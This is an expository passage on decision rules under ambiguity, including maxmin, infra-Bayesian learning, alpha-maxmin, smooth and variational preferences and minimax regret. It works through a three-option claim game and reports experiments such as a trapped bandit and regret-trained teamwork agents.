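If an agent knows nothing about its counterpart, its credal set contains every probability distribution over the counterpart's three possible claims. Claiming 30 has a worst-case expected payoff of 30. Claiming 50 or 70 has a worst-case expected payoff of 0, because the set includes the distribution in which the counterpart is certain to claim 70. The agent therefore claims 30.

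If the set of probability distributions is large enough to include certainty of each possible move, the agent can ignore the probabilities and judge each action by its payoff against the worst move. An expected payoff is an average of the payoffs against single moves, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. In this case, the rule coincides with the minimax criterion, which the statistician Abraham Wald considered reasonable in 1950 for cases where a prior does not exist or the experimenter doesn't know it.

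In the partial-knowledge version, where the probability *p* of a 70 lies between 0.1 and 0.5, a claim of 50 has an expected payoff between 25 and 45. Under the worst-case rule, the agent considers only the 25, so it still claims 30. Randomizing between the two claims doesn't help, because at *p* = 0.5 any chance of claiming 50 lowers the expected payoff below 30. In other problems, such as the two-urn one, randomizing can raise the worst-case payoff.

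The agent's claim changes if the set shrinks far enough at its upper end.

| Credible values of *p* | Worst-case value of claiming 50 | Agent's claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 only | 35 | 50 |
| 0 to 0.39 | 30.5 | 50 |
| 0 to 0.41 | 29.5 | 30 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 25 | 30 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 30 |

The claim doesn't depend on the lower end of the range, so evidence that the counterpart might be friendly has no effect on it unless that evidence rules out the worst values of *p*.

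### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

The maxmin rule covers a single choice. An agent that meets the same counterpart repeatedly also needs a learning method that works even when none of its hypotheses describes the counterpart completely. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for this purpose.

An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis assigns a probability to everything the agent might observe, whereas an infra-Bayesian hypothesis assigns a credal set to each action the agent might take, without specifying which distribution in the set will apply. The distribution can change from round to round and depend on everything that has happened so far. Such a hypothesis can be true even if the environment is far too complicated for the agent to model, as long as the environment stays within the hypothesis's limits.

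Kosoy's example is a program that sets the traffic lights in a small city. People in one neighborhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema, and a third road crosses both routes. The average total number of leisure trips is constant but unknown. The split between beach and cinema depends on the weather, the films showing and perhaps the lights themselves, and nobody can predict it. Each hypothesis fixes the total and leaves the split open. The program can learn the total from experience, and it plans for the worst split.

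*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities work fairly well for the robot's own movements and the objects it handles, but its hypotheses about people have to be sets of probability distributions, partly because people may react to what the robot did earlier. In the claim game, a hypothesis might be that the counterpart never claims 30 and that the probability of it claiming 70 is at most 0.2 in every round. This hypothesis fits both a counterpart that always claims 50 and one that occasionally raises its claims for reasons of its own.

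Each hypothesis allows a set of probability distributions, and the agent values an action by the worst distribution in that set. The agent can still assign ordinary probabilities to the hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues distinguish two ways of combining hypotheses. In a classical mixture, the agent gives each hypothesis a weight and averages their worst-case values. In a Knightian mixture, the agent pools the sets without weights and takes the worst case over all of them. The theory has its own update rule, which accounts for the value in branches that observation has ruled out.

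Worst-case planning differs from Bayesian reasoning against Omega, the predictor that picks whichever question Bob will get wrong. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* contrasts Bob with Ingrid, whose credal set contains every way Omega's choice of question might depend on the answers. For any bets she might make, some distribution in the set has Omega choosing the question she gets wrong, so her worst-case payoff is negative. Refusing to bet has a payoff of zero, so she refuses. She would also refuse if Omega picked its questions by tossing a coin, giving up a bet worth five cents a round.

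### What the learning guarantees say

The usual measure of learning is regret, which is what the agent could have earned minus what it did earn. In infra-Bayesian theory, the benchmark for what it could have earned is the value that the true hypothesis guarantees. Suppose that, under the true hypothesis, the counterpart never claims 30 and claims 70 with probability at most 0.2. A claim of 50 then guarantees an average of 40, so the benchmark for 100 rounds is 4,000 units. An agent that earns 3,700 has a regret of 300. If the counterpart never claims 70 and the agent claims 50 throughout, it earns 5,000 and its regret is −1,000.

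This is a weaker standard than the more common one, which compares the agent with the best fixed action in hindsight. Kosoy accepts the weaker standard in order to assume so little about the environment. Appel and Kosoy add that the stronger standard is sometimes unattainable. For one family of multi-step problems, the unavoidable regret against the best action in hindsight grows exponentially with the number of steps.

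Kosoy's algorithm for meeting the lower bar is optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic within each one:

1. Start with every hypothesis in some class.
2. Find the remaining hypothesis that guarantees the most, and take the action that is best under it.
3. Repeat this action until the average outcome carries enough information to narrow the class substantially.
4. Discard the hypotheses that do not fit that average, and go back to step 2.

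If the optimistic hypothesis is right, the agent gets the value it predicts. If the agent gets noticeably less, it drops the hypothesis because the outcomes contradict it. Kosoy proves that the total regret after *N* rounds grows no faster than √*N*, apart from logarithmic factors. The bound on the average shortfall per round over 10,000 rounds is therefore roughly a tenth of that over 100 rounds. Regret grows only logarithmically when there is a clear gap, in a sense the thesis defines, between hypotheses that recommend different actions.

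These bounds require each hypothesis to restrict the average outcome by linear equations, as the fixed total of trips does. Kosoy found that simple problems in which each hypothesis is an inequality on the expected reward often have poor bounds. An agent with a short list of options can still handle hypotheses such as "at most 0.2" by using existing algorithms for adversarial bandits, which are repeated choices among fixed options whose payoffs may change arbitrarily.

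Appel and Kosoy generalize the framework to a much wider range of repeated decisions. For reinforcement learning with *S* states, *A* actions and *T* episodes of *H* steps each, they prove a regret bound of *H*√(*S*³*AT*), again ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew with *T* to the power 2/3. They also show that an agent with low regret does well when conditions are better than the worst case. A loose hypothesis and a tight one can both be true of the same counterpart, and the agent's average reward comes close to or exceeds the best guarantee among the true hypotheses. If both "at most 0.5" and "at most 0.2" are true of a counterpart that never claims 30, the relevant guarantee is 40, not 30.

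The discussion so far leaves out how much computation the agent needs. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, October 2026) gives an algorithm for robust bandits, the newer name for imprecise bandits, that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Its regret over *T* rounds is of order √*T*, and no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. The algorithm works for one special case, in which the agent's options and the possible outcomes each fill a ball, rewards are linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations.

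The researchers started with a simpler algorithm that plays each option for a fixed block of rounds and then checks whether the average outcome is surprising. Its regret grows as *T* to the power 2/3. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, given the researchers' notes, found the improvement to √*T*. The improved algorithm ends a block as soon as the outcomes are surprising enough, so it wastes fewer rounds on options that do worse than expected.

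Small changes to the special case make the problem NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. One such change is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite list of possibilities, which is the natural way to describe a counterpart with only a few possible moves. Much of the difficulty is in planning, because even an agent that knew the true hypothesis would struggle to find the option with the best guarantee. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case where planning is easy but learning is still hard.

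The hardness results for planning do not apply to the claim game. They concern agents that choose from a continuous set of options, such as contracts whose terms can take any value within some range, whereas the agent in the claim game has only three claims. With finitely many options, the problem reduces to an adversarial bandit, and a standard algorithm called Exp3 achieves regret of order √*T* in polynomial time.

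### The first working agent

Aryal and colleagues published the first implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent in May 2026. The agent stores each credal set as a finite list of extreme cases, as a polygon can be described by its corners. At each step, it computes the worst-case value of each candidate policy, follows the one with the highest, and updates its beliefs on the result. As a check, the researchers first gave the agent a single extreme case, which should make it an ordinary Bayesian. Its results exactly matched a Bayesian agent's on four two-armed bandits (repeated choices between two options with unknown payoffs).

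The next test involves ambiguity. Option 1 pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and option 2 pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism picks new probabilities at every step, so past payoffs don't reliably predict the next one. The infra-Bayesian agent always takes option 2, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4, while option 1 guarantees only 0.3. Its regret is at most 0.3 per step, which occurs when option 2 pays 0.4 on average and option 1 would have paid 0.7. A Bayesian whose prior favors option 1 risks a regret of 0.5 per step, since option 1 may pay 0.3 on average when option 2 would have paid 0.8.

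This comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because Aryal and colleagues gave the Bayesian agents priors concentrated on single corners of the range. They acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose option 2. The test does show that the infra-Bayesian agent needs no prior over the range to make that choice.

The most informative experiment is a bandit problem with a trap. One option gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the option with the higher chance of reward also sometimes brings a penalty of 1,000. In a safe world, there is no penalty. The infra-Bayesian agent treats the type of world as ambiguous but uses ordinary probabilities for which option has the higher chance of reward. Aryal and colleagues compared it with two Bayesian agents. The greedy agent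 always takes the option that currently looks best. The other uses Thompson sampling, which means it draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. This makes it explore more.

| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Prior chance of a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th-percentile regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
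| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

When nearly all worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a greedy Bayesian with the correct prior. Both do far better than Bayesians who wrongly believe that the world is almost certainly safe. When nearly all worlds are safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret is about 100 times that of the greedy Bayesian. The infra-Bayesian agent learns which option gives more reward and then avoids that option for the rest of the run.

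The figures fit runs of 100 choices with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each time the agent takes the trapped option. Taking it then lowers the average payoff by 9.6 compared with the other option, while avoiding the better option in a safe world lowers it by 0.4. A Bayesian who knows which option has the higher payoff should therefore avoid that option whenever the probability of a risky world is above 4 percent. The badly calibrated Bayesians started at 1 percent, but one who started at 10 or 50 percent would have been cautious too, so the experiment is better evidence about the danger of confident mistakes than about priors in general.

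Aryal and colleagues also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already guessed what the agent will do. A transparent box holds $1. An opaque box holds $10 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the opaque box earns 10α on average, while taking both earns 11 − 10α. Taking only the opaque box is better when α is above 0.55. The agent made the better choice on both sides of this threshold. An agent that treats the contents as fixed, as causal decision theory recommends, takes both boxes however accurate the predictor is.

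The agent had nothing to learn in this test because its designers gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. But the test shows how evaluating whole policies can change a bargain. If the counterpart in the claim game foresees the agent's claim and makes the best reply, a policy of claiming 70 earns 70, so the agent would choose it. If the agent also considers it credible that the counterpart can't foresee its claim and will claim 70 regardless, the worst-case value of that policy drops to 0 and the agent goes back to claiming 30.

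The implementation handles only small problems with a finite number of outcomes and no state carried between steps, so it cannot yet bargain over several rounds in which earlier moves change what is possible later. Its regret still grows linearly with time, whereas the theory gives √*N* growth. The theory also covers decision processes with many states, and the introductory series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* includes an algorithm for finding optimal policies in them when the number of steps is finite.

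### Whether the rule is too cautious

The trap experiment puts a number on the most common complaint about maxmin, and the claim game has a similar imbalance. In the partial-knowledge version, claiming 30 instead of 50 gains 5 units on average if *p* is 0.5, but it loses 15 if *p* is 0.1. The rule accepts the larger possible loss to avoid the smaller one because it looks only at the lowest payoff. (Minimax regret, one of the compromise rules, compares these shortfalls directly.)

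Defenders can reply that an agent does not have to put everything it can imagine into one credal set. Suppose it gives most of its weight to the hypothesis that the counterpart never claims 30 and claims 70 with probability at most 0.3. It gives the remaining weight *w* to the hypothesis that the counterpart might do anything. In the worst case, claiming 50 is worth 35 under the first hypothesis and 0 under the second, while claiming 30 is worth 30 under both. The agent therefore claims 50 if 35 × (1 − *w*) is more than 30, or *w* is below 1/7, so a modest suspicion that the counterpart might do anything doesn't force it to settle for 30. Hypotheses under which everything is lost whatever the agent does don't affect the choice, because they lower the value of every claim equally.

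Choosing the weights raises some of the same problems as choosing a prior, since the agent has to decide whether *w* is above or below 1/7. The regret bounds are a better answer for an agent that will play many rounds, because they hold for every hypothesis in the class and so do not depend on the weights.

Learning can correct overcaution only if the agent's hypotheses connect past rounds to future ones. An agent whose only hypothesis is that *p* lies between 0.1 and 0.5 and may change in every round will still claim 30 after 1,000 rounds with hardly any 70s. This could be wise, because the counterpart may be building up trust to exploit later. But if the agent also considers hypotheses with a lower maximum for *p*, such as "never above 0.2", it can try claiming 50 and return to 30 if the 70s become too frequent. The designer has to provide those additional hypotheses.

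A related problem is that the maxmin agent's claim can depend on exactly where the set of credible values ends. An agent whose highest credible value of *p* is 0.39 claims 50, while one whose highest is 0.41 claims 30. Evidence about a stranger is unlikely to justify choosing one of these limits over the other. The Bayesian faces the same threshold but averages over all the credible values of *p*, whereas the maxmin agent's choice depends only on an extreme value, and extremes are usually what the agent knows least about.

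In return, the agent is guaranteed an expected payoff at least as high as the value it calculated, provided the true odds are in the set. A Bayesian's expected payoff can fall below the calculated value when the prior is wrong. The guarantee matters a lot when a bad result would be ruinous, as in the trap experiment, and much less when the worst outcome is a slightly smaller share of 100 units.

### Worst cases that would hurt the counterpart too

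In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses, so an opponent who pursues its own interest also does the agent as much harm as it can. Most bargaining isn't zero-sum. If the agent claims 50 in the claim game, the worst thing the counterpart can do is claim 70, which leaves both with nothing when the counterpart could have had 50. Guarding against that move seems to mean guarding against a counterpart that would give up its own gain to hurt the agent.

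Kosoy replies that the opponent in the mathematics is imaginary. The calculation has the same form as a zero-sum game, but the opponent only represents caution about what the agent can't quantify. The rule therefore doesn't predict that the real counterpart will be spiteful. If the agent knows that the counterpart looks after its own interests, the agent should use that knowledge to remove distributions from the credal set.

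In the claim game, to rule out a claim of 70, the agent must know something about the counterpart's beliefs as well as that it is self-interested. Suppose the counterpart believes that the agent will claim 30 with probability *q* and 50 otherwise. Claiming 50 earns the counterpart 50 for certain, and claiming 70 earns it 70 × *q* on average, so it prefers 70 only if *q* is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. If the agent is sure that *q* is lower, it can drop 70 from the set. Claiming 50 then guarantees the agent 50, and the maxmin rule recommends it.

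Planning for the worst case can bring it about, because the counterpart's beliefs may depend on the agent's rule. A counterpart that knows it faces a maxmin agent with a wide credal set will expect the agent to claim 30 and will claim 70 out of self-interest. The agent still receives its guaranteed 30 units, but its caution has made 70 the counterpart's best claim.

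## Compromises between the worst case and the average

When the probability *p* that the opponent claims 70 lies between 0.1 and 0.5, a maxmin agent claims 30 because a claim of 50 might be worth only 25. It ignores the possibility that a claim of 50 might be worth 45. Several other rules are also cautious about unknown odds but take more than the lowest value into account. They don't all recommend the same claim, and each requires different information from the designer.

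### Weighing the worst case against the best

Alpha-maxmin expected utility uses both ends of the range. If *EU*(*f*, *P*) is the expected utility of act *f* under distribution *P*, and *C* is the credal set, the value of the act is

*V*(*f*) = α × min over *P* in *C* of *EU*(*f*, *P*) + (1 − α) × max over *P* in *C* of *EU*(*f*, *P*).

In words, the agent finds the lowest and highest expected utility the act could have and averages them, with weight α on the lowest. This is the maxmin rule when α is 1 and pure optimism when α is 0. *Location Invariance and Games with Ambiguity* (Hartmann and Kelsey, 2024) interprets α as the agent's attitude to ambiguity and the set *C* as its beliefs.

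In the partial-knowledge version of the claim game, a claim of 50 is worth 25α + 45(1 − α), or 45 − 20α. This is more than 30 when α is below 0.75, so even a fairly pessimistic agent claims 50.

The rule does worse when the agent knows nothing about its counterpart. Claims of 50 and 70 both have a worst case of 0, and their best cases are 50 and 70, so the agent values them at 50(1 − α) and 70(1 − α). It therefore never claims 50, but claims 70 if α is below 4/7 and 30 if α is above that. A claim of 50 succeeds against two of the counterpart's three moves and a claim of 70 against only one, but this doesn't affect the choice because the rule uses only each claim's best and worst payoffs.

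Neo-additive beliefs fix this by adding a best guess. The agent has a distribution *Q* that it trusts only partly, with a degree of distrust δ between 0 and 1. The value of an act is

*V*(*f*) = (1 − δ) × *EU*(*f*, *Q*) + δ × [α × worst payoff + (1 − α) × best payoff].

Hartmann and Kelsey describe the corresponding credal set, which contains every distribution that gives each event at least 1 − δ times its probability under *Q*. For *Q*, the agent could use the mixture of reasoners from adversarial risk analysis, under which a claim of 50 is worth 44.4. With α = 1, the agent still claims 50 if its distrust is below about 0.32.

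With α = 0.5, increasing distrust makes the agent first more cautious and then bolder. It claims 50 until δ reaches about 0.74, 30 from there to about 0.82, and 70 beyond that. It becomes bolder because the optimistic half of the rule starts to dominate as the agent's best guess loses influence. A designer who wants an agent to be careful with strangers should probably keep α well above one half.

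The buying and selling prices from the Bayesian debate give another reason to avoid a low α. Consider a ticket that pays 100 if the counterpart claims 70. An agent with α = 0.75 would buy it for up to 20 and sell it for at least 40. An agent with α = 0.25 would buy it for up to 40 and sell it for as little as 20. If the second agent judged each trade separately, someone could sell it a ticket for 39, buy the ticket back for 21, and make 18 for certain.

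The axioms behind alpha-maxmin are less settled than those behind maxmin. Hartmann and Kelsey note that a well-known set of axioms from 2004 is inconsistent when the number of states is finite, as it is in the claim game. Later papers have proposed alternatives.

### Weighting the whole credal set

The smooth model of ambiguity takes every distribution in the credal set into account. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, give the agent a second-order belief μ, which says how likely each distribution is to be the right one. (A journal published the paper in 2005.) The value of an act is

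*V*(*f*) = Σ μ(*P*) × φ(*EU*(*f*, *P*)),

where the sum runs over the distributions in the set and φ is an increasing function. In words, the agent works out the expected utility of the act under each distribution, transforms each figure with φ, and averages the results.

If φ is a straight line, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian with a prior over priors. If φ is concave, meaning that it flattens as expected utility rises, a drop in expected utility counts for more than an equal gain, so the agent dislikes options whose expected utility varies from one distribution to another. Hanany and Klibanoff (2008), in *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, show how this produces the usual choices with Ellsberg's three-color urn. Their agent thinks that an unknown color has probability 2/9 or 4/9, with equal weight on each. The average is 1/3, the same as for the known color, but a concave φ makes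 the known color the better bet.

In the claim game, suppose the agent puts equal weight on *p* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.5 and uses φ(*x*) = −exp(−*kx*). Klibanoff and colleagues show that this function represents constant ambiguity aversion of strength *k*. A claim of 50 has an expected payoff of 45 if *p* = 0.1 and 25 if *p* = 0.5. With *k* = 0.1, its value is the average of −exp(−4.5) and −exp(−2.5), which is −0.047. A claim of 30 has a lower value, −exp(−3) or −0.050, so the agent claims 50. The table converts such values into the sure payoffs that the agent would find equally good.

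| *k* | Sure payoff as good as claiming 50 | Agent's claim |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 35 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 30.7 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 28.4 | 30 |
| very large | 25 | 30 |

The claim changes when *k* is about 0.12. At one end of the table the agent is a Bayesian who expects *p* to be 0.3, and at the other end it follows the maxmin rule.

Unlike a maxmin agent, this agent responds to encouraging evidence even when the evidence doesn't rule out the worst case. If such evidence leads the agent with *k* = 0.2 to put only a quarter of its weight on *p* = 0.5, a claim of 50 becomes as good as a certain 31.7, and the agent makes the claim.

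Klibanoff and colleagues see the smooth model's main advantage as separating what the agent believes from how averse it is to ambiguity. A maxmin agent's credal set reflects both. If one maxmin agent uses a range from 0.1 to 0.39 and another uses 0.1 to 0.5, the first may have better information or may just be less averse to ambiguity. In the smooth model, μ represents the agent's information and φ represents its aversion, so a designer can change one without changing the other.

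The drawback is that the agent needs a probability for each distribution, which is much the same guess that the Bayesian had to make. But the model lets the agent be more cautious about that guess than about the known odds of a fair coin.

It is also unclear what makes one distribution the "right" one when the uncertainty concerns another agent. The smooth model's original axioms involve bets on which distribution is right, and someone has to be able to settle those bets. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, give the model a newer foundation and study the case where the agent believes that data could in principle reveal the true odds. That belief is reasonable for a counterpart with fixed habits, but much less so for one that changes its behavior in response to the agent.

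### Charging a penalty for implausible odds

A credal set treats each distribution as either fully credible or not credible at all, which is why a maxmin agent's claim could depend on whether the set ended at 0.39 or 0.41. Variational preferences replace the boundary with a penalty. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, use the formula

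*V*(*f*) = min over all *P* of [*EU*(*f*, *P*) + *c*(*P*)],

where *c*(*P*) is zero or more and is larger for distributions the agent takes less seriously. In words, the agent looks for the distribution that makes the act look worst, but an implausible distribution gets a handicap. The maxmin rule is the special case where *c* is zero inside the credal set and infinite outside it.

The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent had earlier proposed another special case, multiplier preferences, which macroeconomists often use. The agent has a reference distribution *Q*, and the penalty is θ times the relative entropy of *P* with respect to *Q*, which is Σ *P*(*s*) × ln(*P*(*s*)/*Q*(*s*)). Relative entropy is zero when the distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. A large θ penalizes departures from *Q* heavily, which means that the agent trusts *Q*.

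Suppose the reference distribution assigns probability 0.3 to a 70 and 0.7 to a 50. The second column below gives the value of *p* that minimizes payoff plus penalty.

| θ | Minimizing *p* | Expected payoff of claiming 50 | Penalty | Value | Agent's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.41 | 29.3 | 2.9 | 32.2 | 50 |
| 50 | 0.54 | 23.1 | 6.1 | 29.2 | 30 |

The agent's claim changes when θ is about 57. With θ = 50, the minimizing *p* is above 0.5, although the agent was supposed to know that *p* is at most 0.5. A designer can enforce that limit by making the penalty infinite for *p* above 0.5, but this raises the value only to 29.4, so the agent still claims 30.

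The multiplier rule departs less from the Bayesian approach than it first appears to. Solving the minimization gives

*V*(*f*) = −θ × ln Σ *Q*(*s*) × exp(−*u*(*f*(*s*))/θ).

This ranks the three claims exactly as a Bayesian would who accepted the reference odds and had the more cautious utility function −exp(−*u*/θ), so the two agents would play the claim game identically. Soares's advice to put caution into the utilities would produce the same behavior here. The two agents behave differently when they also face known odds, such as a fair coin, because the multiplier agent applies its penalty only where the odds are uncertain.

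Multiplier preferences also share a weakness with Bayesian learning. If the reference distribution gives a move zero probability, the penalty for any distribution that gives it a positive probability is infinite, so the agent ignores the move however small θ is.

### Minimizing the largest regret

Minimax regret changes what the agent tries to guard against. The regret of an option in some state is the payoff of the best option in that state minus the payoff of the option itself:

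regret(*a*, *s*) = max over *b* of *u*(*b*, *s*) − *u*(*a*, *s*).

The agent picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Jürg Niehans in 1948 and Savage in 1951 introduced this rule independently. *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* (2023) lists its later uses in economics, including monopoly pricing, the regulation of monopolists, and contest design.

Halpern and Pass (2008), in *Iterated Regret Minimization*, apply it to games by treating the other player's possible moves as the states. The claim game then has these regrets.

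| Agent's claim | Counterpart claims 30 | Counterpart claims 50 | Counterpart claims 70 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| 50 | 20 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 70 | 0 | 50 | 30 | 50 |

An agent that knows nothing about its counterpart should claim 50. Maxmin recommends 30 in the same situation, and alpha-maxmin recommends 30 or 70.

The agent can do better by randomizing, if it averages regret over its own random choices. Suppose it claims 70 with probability 2/7, 50 with probability 2/5 and 30 with probability 11/35. Its expected regret is then about 20.6 whatever the counterpart does, compared with up to 30 if it always claims 50. This helps only if the counterpart can't see which claim the agent drew before making its own.

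In the partial-knowledge version, a claim of 30 can average as much as 15 less than the best claim, and a claim of 50 at most 5 less, so the agent claims 50. The choice between the two depends on whether the midpoint of the range is below 0.4, so this rule weights both ends of the range equally, as alpha-maxmin does with α = 0.5.

The result for total ignorance doesn't depend on having only three possible claims. Halpern and Pass consider a version in which each player names any whole number from 0 to 100. A player who claims *x* has a regret of 100 − *x* if the other player claims 0. If the other player claims 101 − *x*, the first player gets nothing but could have had *x* − 1, so the regret is *x* − 1. The larger of these two regrets is smallest when *x* is 50 or 51. Halpern and Pass then apply the rule again, assuming that both players choose one of those two numbers, and only 50 is left.

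They also apply repeated regret minimization to the Traveler's Dilemma. Two travelers each ask an airline for between $2 and $100. If they ask for the same amount, they get it. Otherwise both get the lower amount, plus $2 for the one who asked for less and minus $2 for the other. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to ask for $2, but under repeated regret minimization both ask for $97. When 51 members of the Game Theory Society submitted strategies for this game, asking for $97 did best, with an average of $85.09, while asking for $2 earned an average of $3.92.

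The second round of reasoning is hard to justify, however, because a player who was sure the other would ask for $97 should ask for $96. Halpern and Pass answer that players mostly assume nothing about each other and give only a tiny weight to the possibility that the other player also minimizes regret. That fits strangers fairly well, but it makes the second round little more than a way of breaking ties.

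### How the menu changes the ranking

Regret depends on the best available option, so adding or removing an option can change how the agent ranks the others. Suppose the agent may claim only 30 or 50, while the counterpart can still make all three claims. Claiming 30 then has a largest regret of 20, because the agent could have received at most 50. Claiming 50 still has a largest regret of 30, so the agent claims 30. If the agent may also claim 70, the largest regret of claiming 30 rises to 40, and the agent claims 50 instead.

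This violates a condition that economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) notes that people have recognized this weakness since Savage's original paper and that such violations are very common under minimax regret. The rule can also produce cycles when the agent compares options two at a time, and the claim game contains one:

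- Between 30 and 50, the largest regrets are 20 and 30, so the agent prefers 30.
- Between 50 and 70, they are 20 and 50, so it prefers 50.
- Between 70 and 30, they are 30 and 40, so it prefers 70.

Some theorists accept this consequence of the rule. Jörg Stoye has given eight axioms that together imply minimax regret, and one can argue that the value of an option does depend on what else the agent could have done.

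That defense is weaker when a counterpart can influence the menu. A counterpart that wants the agent to claim 30 could propose a rule that nobody may claim more than 50, and then evade the rule itself. The agent might accept the limit because it never meant to claim 70, and would then lower its claim from 50 to 30.

Adding an option can have the same effect. Suppose the counterpart offers the agent a side bet that it can take instead of making a claim. The bet pays 80 if the counterpart claims 70 and nothing otherwise. The largest regret of claiming 50 is now 80, because the agent could have won the bet. The largest regret is 50 for claiming 30 and 70 for taking the bet, so the agent turns down the bet and claims 30. The counterpart can then safely claim 70 without ever paying the 80.

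Before the interaction starts, designers can reduce the problem by fixing the list of options used to calculate regret. The agent then measures every choice against that list, whatever offers or restrictions come later. It may end up comparing its choices with options it no longer has, but the counterpart can't change the comparison.

### Training AI agents to minimize regret

In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) tested the rule on AI agents that must cooperate with partners they have not met before. They trained agents on the distribution over partners that was worst for them, measured by either payoff or regret, and compared both kinds with an agent trained on all partners equally often.

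The first test was a three-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The training partners were nine simple strategies, such as always defecting or copying the other player's last move.

| Agent trained to | Average payoff | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
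| maximize the lowest payoff | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| minimize the largest regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 |
| do well on average | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 |

Each agent did best on the measure it was trained on. The agent that maximized its lowest payoff had mostly learned to defect. Its worst-case partner always defects, so it trained with little else and never learned how to respond to a partner that cooperates. Villin and colleagues suggest that another policy could have had the same lowest payoff with much less regret. When they tested the agents with 512 randomly altered versions of the training partners, the regret-trained agent still had the lowest maximum regret (4.35), but the defecting agent now had the highest average payoff.

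The second test was a cooking game in which two players share a kitchen and earn 20 points for each soup. With new partners, the agent trained on the lowest payoff averaged 196 points, the regret-trained agent 172 and the agent trained on the average 151. On a separate set of standard test partners, the agent trained on the lowest payoff also had less regret than the regret-trained agent (118 compared with 187). Each figure is an average over only three training runs. One likely difficulty is that calculating regret requires knowing how well the best possible agent would do with each partner. Villin and colleagues could calculate this exactly in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the cooking game they had to estimate it by training another agent for every partner.

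Training an agent to minimize regret has an advantage over training it to maximize its lowest payoff when some partners make success impossible. An agent trained on its lowest payoff may face only those partners and learn nothing. Regret-based training skips them, because no agent could have done better with them and the regret is therefore zero.

Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, built a program that creates partners to maximize the agent's regret, and found that this objective rewards creating saboteurs. Such a partner can work well with its ideal teammate but wreck the task as soon as the agent does anything unexpected. The agent then has very high regret but learns little about cooperating with reasonable partners.

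Wang and colleagues prevent this by rewarding the partner-creating program when each partner does well with its ideal teammate, and by applying that reward from every situation that comes up in training, not just from the start of the task. The resulting agents worked considerably better with unfamiliar partners than agents trained by earlier methods. The designer still has to decide which partners are worth preparing for, just as the designer of a maxmin agent has to choose its credal set.

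### Regret in games with several players

Halpern and Pass give each player a rule for choosing without knowing the others' strategies. Other work looks for equilibria among players who all care about regret. In *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012), Hyafil and Boutilier assume that players don't know each other's types, such as how much each values an item, and can't assign probabilities to them. In a minimax-regret equilibrium, each player's strategy minimizes that player's largest regret over the types the others might have, given what each type would do.

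Konczer (2025), in *Non-Cooperative Games with Uncertainty*, extends the idea to any finite game with an unknown factor that affects all the players. In what Konczer calls an extended equilibrium, each player has a strategy, which may be random, and a set of odds for the unknown factor. Two conditions must hold:

1. No player can raise its expected utility, calculated with its own odds, by changing only its own strategy.
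2. Each player's odds are the ones that make its expected regret as large as possible.

One can picture each player facing an imaginary opponent who chooses the odds to maximize that player's regret. Konczer proves that every finite game of this kind has at least one equilibrium, using an argument modeled on Nash's.

The example is a battle between two generals who can't predict the weather. The attacker takes an upper or a lower route, and the defender guards one of them. In calm weather, the defender wins if both choose the same route. A storm destroys any army that attacks by the upper route.

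| | Chooses the upper route | Odds given to calm weather | Chance of winning by own odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | 0.293 | 0.707 | 0.586 |
| Attacker | 0.586 | 0.414 | 0.293 |

Each general gives more weight to the weather that is worse for their own side. One of them must win, so their chances should add up to 1, but their own estimates add up to only 0.879. Konczer calls the missing 0.121 a "perceived price of uncertainty". No single forecast shared by both generals would lead them to the same pair of strategies.

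Konczer also proves a "No Fictional Faith" theorem, which states that players never become certain about the unknown factor unless it makes no difference to their best choice. The method therefore doesn't produce confidence without evidence, although it can give some possibilities a probability of zero.

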